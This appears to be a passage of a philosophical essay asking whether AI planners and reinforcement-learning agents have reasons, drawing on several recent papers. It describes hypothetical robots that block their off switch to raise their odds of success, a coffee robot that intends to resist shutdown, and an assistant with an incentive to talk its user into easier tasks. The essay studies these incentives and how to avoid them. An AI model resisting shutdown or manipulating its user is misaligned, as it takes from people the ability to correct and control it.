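| Open the gate | The robot is at the gate | The gate is open |
| Go through the gate | The robot is at the gate and the gate is open | The robot is in the field |

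The robot is at the shed, the gate is shut, and we type in the goal of being in the field with the wheelbarrow. The planner can work backwards:

1. Only going through the gate puts the robot in the field. That requires the robot to be at the gate and the gate to be open.
2. Only opening the gate makes it open, and the robot has to be at the gate to do that.
3. Only walking from the shed gets the robot to the gate.
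4. Only taking the wheelbarrow gives the robot the wheelbarrow. It has to be at the shed to take it, so it must do this before it walks to the gate.

The planner then prints the plan, which begins "Take the wheelbarrow". Does this mean that the robot ought to take the wheelbarrow?

"The robot ought to take the wheelbarrow" might mean only that it ought to do so *in order to* be in the field with the wheelbarrow, which is true whatever anyone wants. It might instead express a standard-relative ought, with our goal as the standard, or an authoritative ought, meaning that the robot really has most reason to take the wheelbarrow. Nothing in the program supports the authoritative reading. The program would search in the same way for any goal we typed in, however pointless or cruel, and none of its four steps establishes that leading to the goal counts in favour of an action.

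The program doesn't even determine whether the printout is a recommendation. Suppose the farmer wants to keep robots out of his field, so he runs the same program with the same goal to find out how a robot could get in. He reads "Take the wheelbarrow" and locks the shed where he keeps it. The calculation and the printout haven't changed, but he uses them as a warning.

The goal seems to belong to the robot only when we connect the planner to its wheels, and the goal then helps explain why the robot moves. But this doesn't show that the robot has a reason to move. The man in Quinn's example also turns on radios because of the state he is in, and Quinn asked whether that state gives him a reason to do so.

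Philosophers can disagree about whether the connected robot has a reason to take the wheelbarrow even when they know everything about how it works. On Fyfe's account it apparently has one, since its goal moves it as a desire would. On Fehige's it has none, because the thought of the field doesn't please it, and on Smith's it has none because it can't form beliefs about reasons. A more complicated machine might have feelings that we would miss by reading its program, but this is hard to believe of a robot with a table of four actions.

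The planner also illustrates the lesson of Achilles and the Tortoise. If we deleted its search routine and added "take the means to your goals" as a second goal, the robot would stay at the shed, because it would have no way to find the means to either goal.

### Where the table comes from

The planner takes its table of actions for granted. In *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022) observe that most work on practical reasoning does the same. Following the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, they ask how an agent comes to judge that something is a good means. In their account, the agent first collects the past cases in which it tried an action for the same purpose. It then generalises from them and applies the result to its present circumstances, allowing for bad luck and interference.

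Their example is opening a parcel. Knives and scissors may both have worked every time, but someone may have warned the agent that knives can damage the contents. The agent can revise such judgments, because the next case may turn out differently. Our robot could learn this way that the gate sometimes sticks, and then correct its table.

Von Wright thought these judgments were objective, partly because we can check by experience whether an instrument serves its purpose. So "Take the wheelbarrow" can be correct, but it would be mistaken if somebody had padlocked the gate. On this account, though, a judgment is always relative to a purpose. The same knife may be excellent for opening parcels and poor for something else, and the agent can't learn from past experience of knives whether it has any reason to open the parcel.

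### Rewards instead of a goal

Many machines have no explicit goal like the one we typed into the planner. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. It gradually learns a policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation, that earns as much total reward as possible.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what words like "good", "ought" and "reason" could mean for a reinforcement-learning agent. For illustration, they treat the agent's reward as its self-interest. An action is then good for the agent if it earns a positive reward and bad if it earns a negative one. The agent ought to take an action if it is part of the best policy. If a robot loses one point for climbing a hill and gains ten for reaching the quarry beyond it, the climb considered alone is bad for the robot,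 but the robot still ought to make it.

They find it harder to say what a reason would be. A positive reward might be a reason for an action, but we usually expect several reasons for and against the same action. We also expect reasons to be of different kinds, such as promises and harms, and not just numbers we can always add up.

These "oughts" depend on a standard that, as Knoks and Slavkovik put it, comes from the reward function together with "the implicit call to maximize". That call is separate from the rewards, since the same list of rewards could be used in a program that earned as few points as possible. In practice the designer chooses the learning algorithm, so the instruction to maximise comes from the designer, much as the planner's search routine did.

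Knoks and Slavkovik think morality needs its own reward function, which may conflict with the one for self-interest. They discuss "Cake or Death", a toy problem by Abel and colleagues. A machine doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but it can ask. The reward is 1 for baking if baking is ethical, and 3 for killing if killing is. If the two possibilities are equally likely, asking carries no penalty and the wrong choice gets no reward, the expected rewards are 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first. Abel and colleagues conclude that the machine can find the sensible policy. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, if we take this reward function as the moral standard, killing three people is morally right whenever the answer is "kill".

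Calling a reward function ethical does not make its results worth following. Combining the moral rewards with the self-interested ones would not help either, because any weighting produces a third function with a third "ought". Knoks and Slavkovik note that philosophers disagree about whether any "ought" takes every such standard into account. If there is one, a reward function doesn't come to express it just because a machine maximises that function.

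### The coffee robot

A machine may have motivating reasons even if it has no normative ones. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a precise definition of when a machine acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

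In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him and the trouble of starting the fire subtracts 10, so burning the garage scores 90. If the payout were guaranteed anyway, leaving the garage alone would score 100, so he intends to get the payout. If only the car's destruction were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would score 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

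The formal version uses a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what, together with the agent's utilities. It compares the policy π that the agent follows with some alternative, π′. Leaving aside a complication about chance, the agent intends a set of outcomes *Y* if

*EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have made them)*

and no smaller set would do. The last condition keeps Alice's car out, since fixing the payout alone is enough.

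Ward and colleagues apply this to a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were guaranteed to happen anyway, the robot could skip it and still fetch the coffee, so it intends each step as well as the coffee. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its utility. An earlier formal account of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as means, has the same two conditions.

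We often don't know a machine's utilities, so a second definition relies on behaviour. We guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. The two definitions agree if the agent does what is best for it however we change its surroundings, and changes policy only to gain something.

Their clearest test uses a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and one program learned to run to that end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change course. This is good evidence because the experimenters could move the coin without changing the rest of the game.

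The tests on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, are harder to interpret. Ward and colleagues told it to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

But we can guarantee an outcome to a language model only by changing the prompt, which may change other things too. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name led it to give harmlessness more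 weight relative to helpfulness. These were also single demonstrations, so they are better as examples of how one might look for intentions than as evidence of what GPT-4 intended.

None of this shows whether an agent has a normative reason. Bob's intention to collect the insurance explains the fire but doesn't justify it. The woman with the petrol intends to have a gin and tonic, because mixing the drink leads to one in a model of the world as she sees it. The definition doesn't even identify ordinary means-end mistakes. Suppose Alph goes west, which scores 5, when he knows that going east would score 8. By the definition, he intends to gather stones, because staying put would also score 5 if it guaranteed him the same gathering. To criticise him for going west, we have to add that he ought to choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

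### Where do preferences come from?

Expected utility theory covers how to choose actions that satisfy our preferences, and it requires those preferences to be consistent with each other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the theory leaves out the more important question of where those preferences should come from. In the paper's view, human preferences rest on values and reasons, and the theory gives no guidance on why we should value human and animal lives, when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency, or even whether expected utility theory itself is worth following.

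They also deny that rational agents have to obey the theory. The usual argument for obeying it is that anyone who breaks its conditions can lose out in a series of trades. Suppose a robot prefers a full load of stones to a slightly smaller one, but has no preference between either load and a basket of shells. A trader could swap its full load for the shells, and then the shells for the smaller load, leaving the robot worse off than when it started. But Elliott Thornley has pointed out that the robot can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then keeps the shells, and still has no preference between them and the stones.

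A desire-based theorist could accept this reply without thinking that preferences need reasons behind them. Hubin agrees that his theory doesn't assess ultimate ends and denies that this is a defect. Even if human preferences rest on reasons, it doesn't follow that every agent's must. We typed in the planner's goal, and the planner could find a route to the field without any reason behind that goal.

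Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving machines some ability to reason about which preferences to have. A program might start from people's judgments about what is acceptable and derive what else follows from them. This could make a machine much better at detecting that it shouldn't run over the farmer. But the program would start with our judgments, just as the planner started with our goal, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people would ultimately have to evaluate such formal theories against human judgment. If those judgments are sound, the machine will print things that it really ought to do, but it ought to do them because the judgments are sound, not because it printed them.

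In a student thesis on PhilArchive, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan argues that performing well toward a goal is not enough for intelligence. Someone may make a fortune when house prices rise in his neighbourhood without having foreseen the rise, and a student may solve a problem by blindly following the procedure she was taught. Guan proposes that intelligence comes instead from a network of motivations and the ability to adapt.

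Guan's question is about intelligence, and an unintelligent agent might still have reasons. But the thesis also gives a general formula for instrumental rationality, which counts a machine as rational if its performance in some test environment exceeds some threshold. We have to choose the environment, the performance measure and the threshold, so a machine can be rational by one test and not by another. And passing a test doesn't give the machine a reason to do well at what the test measures.

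### Different goals, similar means

Since at least Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), researchers have predicted that capable machines with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources and continued operation. This prediction matters for safety, but it doesn't depend on whether machines have reasons, even though people sometimes express it by saying that any rational agent would have a reason to resist being switched off.

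Suppose we build three robots, which gather stones, shells and driftwood. Each has a 0.8 chance of filling its basket if it stays on all day. There is a 0.3 chance that the farmer will switch a robot off before it has gathered anything, unless it blocks its switch. So each robot's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 if it leaves the switch alone, and 0.8 if it blocks it. We can then argue:

1. Blocking the switch makes each robot more likely to achieve its goal.
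2. Each robot reliably does what makes its goal most likely.
3. So each robot will block its switch.

Nothing in this argument is about reasons, so someone who thinks that no robot has a reason to do anything can accept its prediction. The sceptical Hume could too, since he never denied that passions and beliefs move us. If we replaced the second premise with "each robot *ought* to do what makes its goal most likely", we could conclude only that each robot ought to block the switch. To predict that it will, we would have to add that the robots do what they ought to do.

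Whether a robot will try to prevent its own shutdown depends on facts about the robot. One that doesn't represent its off switch won't plan to block it, and one whose goal is to be off by noon might leave the switch alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report results showing that, for a wide range of utility functions with no time limit, agents that maximise expected utility seek power and avoid shutdown. But they add that almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, can be described as maximising some utility function, so we usually need further assumptions to predict much. Hubin made the same complaint about revealed preference.

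An agent's incentives also depend on whether it has preferences between different situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine an assistant that adds up its rewards from all the tasks its user sets. It would have an incentive to talk the user into setting easier ones. They suggest avoiding this by giving the assistant preferences about how each sequence of tasks goes, but none between one sequence and another. Similarly, a robot might prefer more stones to fewer both on a day when the farmer switches it off at noon and on a day when he leaves it on until dusk, but have no preference between the two sorts of day. Such a robot might be very good at gathering stones, but it would have no reliable tendency to block the switch.

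None of this justifies blocking the switch. The prediction would be just as accurate if the farmer had an excellent reason to switch the robots off and they had no reason to stop him. It would also be a mistake to feel safer just because gathering driftwood is pointless and so gives a robot no reason to resist.

A machine's opinions about reasons could still affect what it does. If it could decide that gathering driftwood was worthless, and gave up goals it thought worthless, we might no longer be able to predict that it would block the switch. We would need to know whether it was likely to think gathering driftwood worthwhile, but not whether that opinion was correct.
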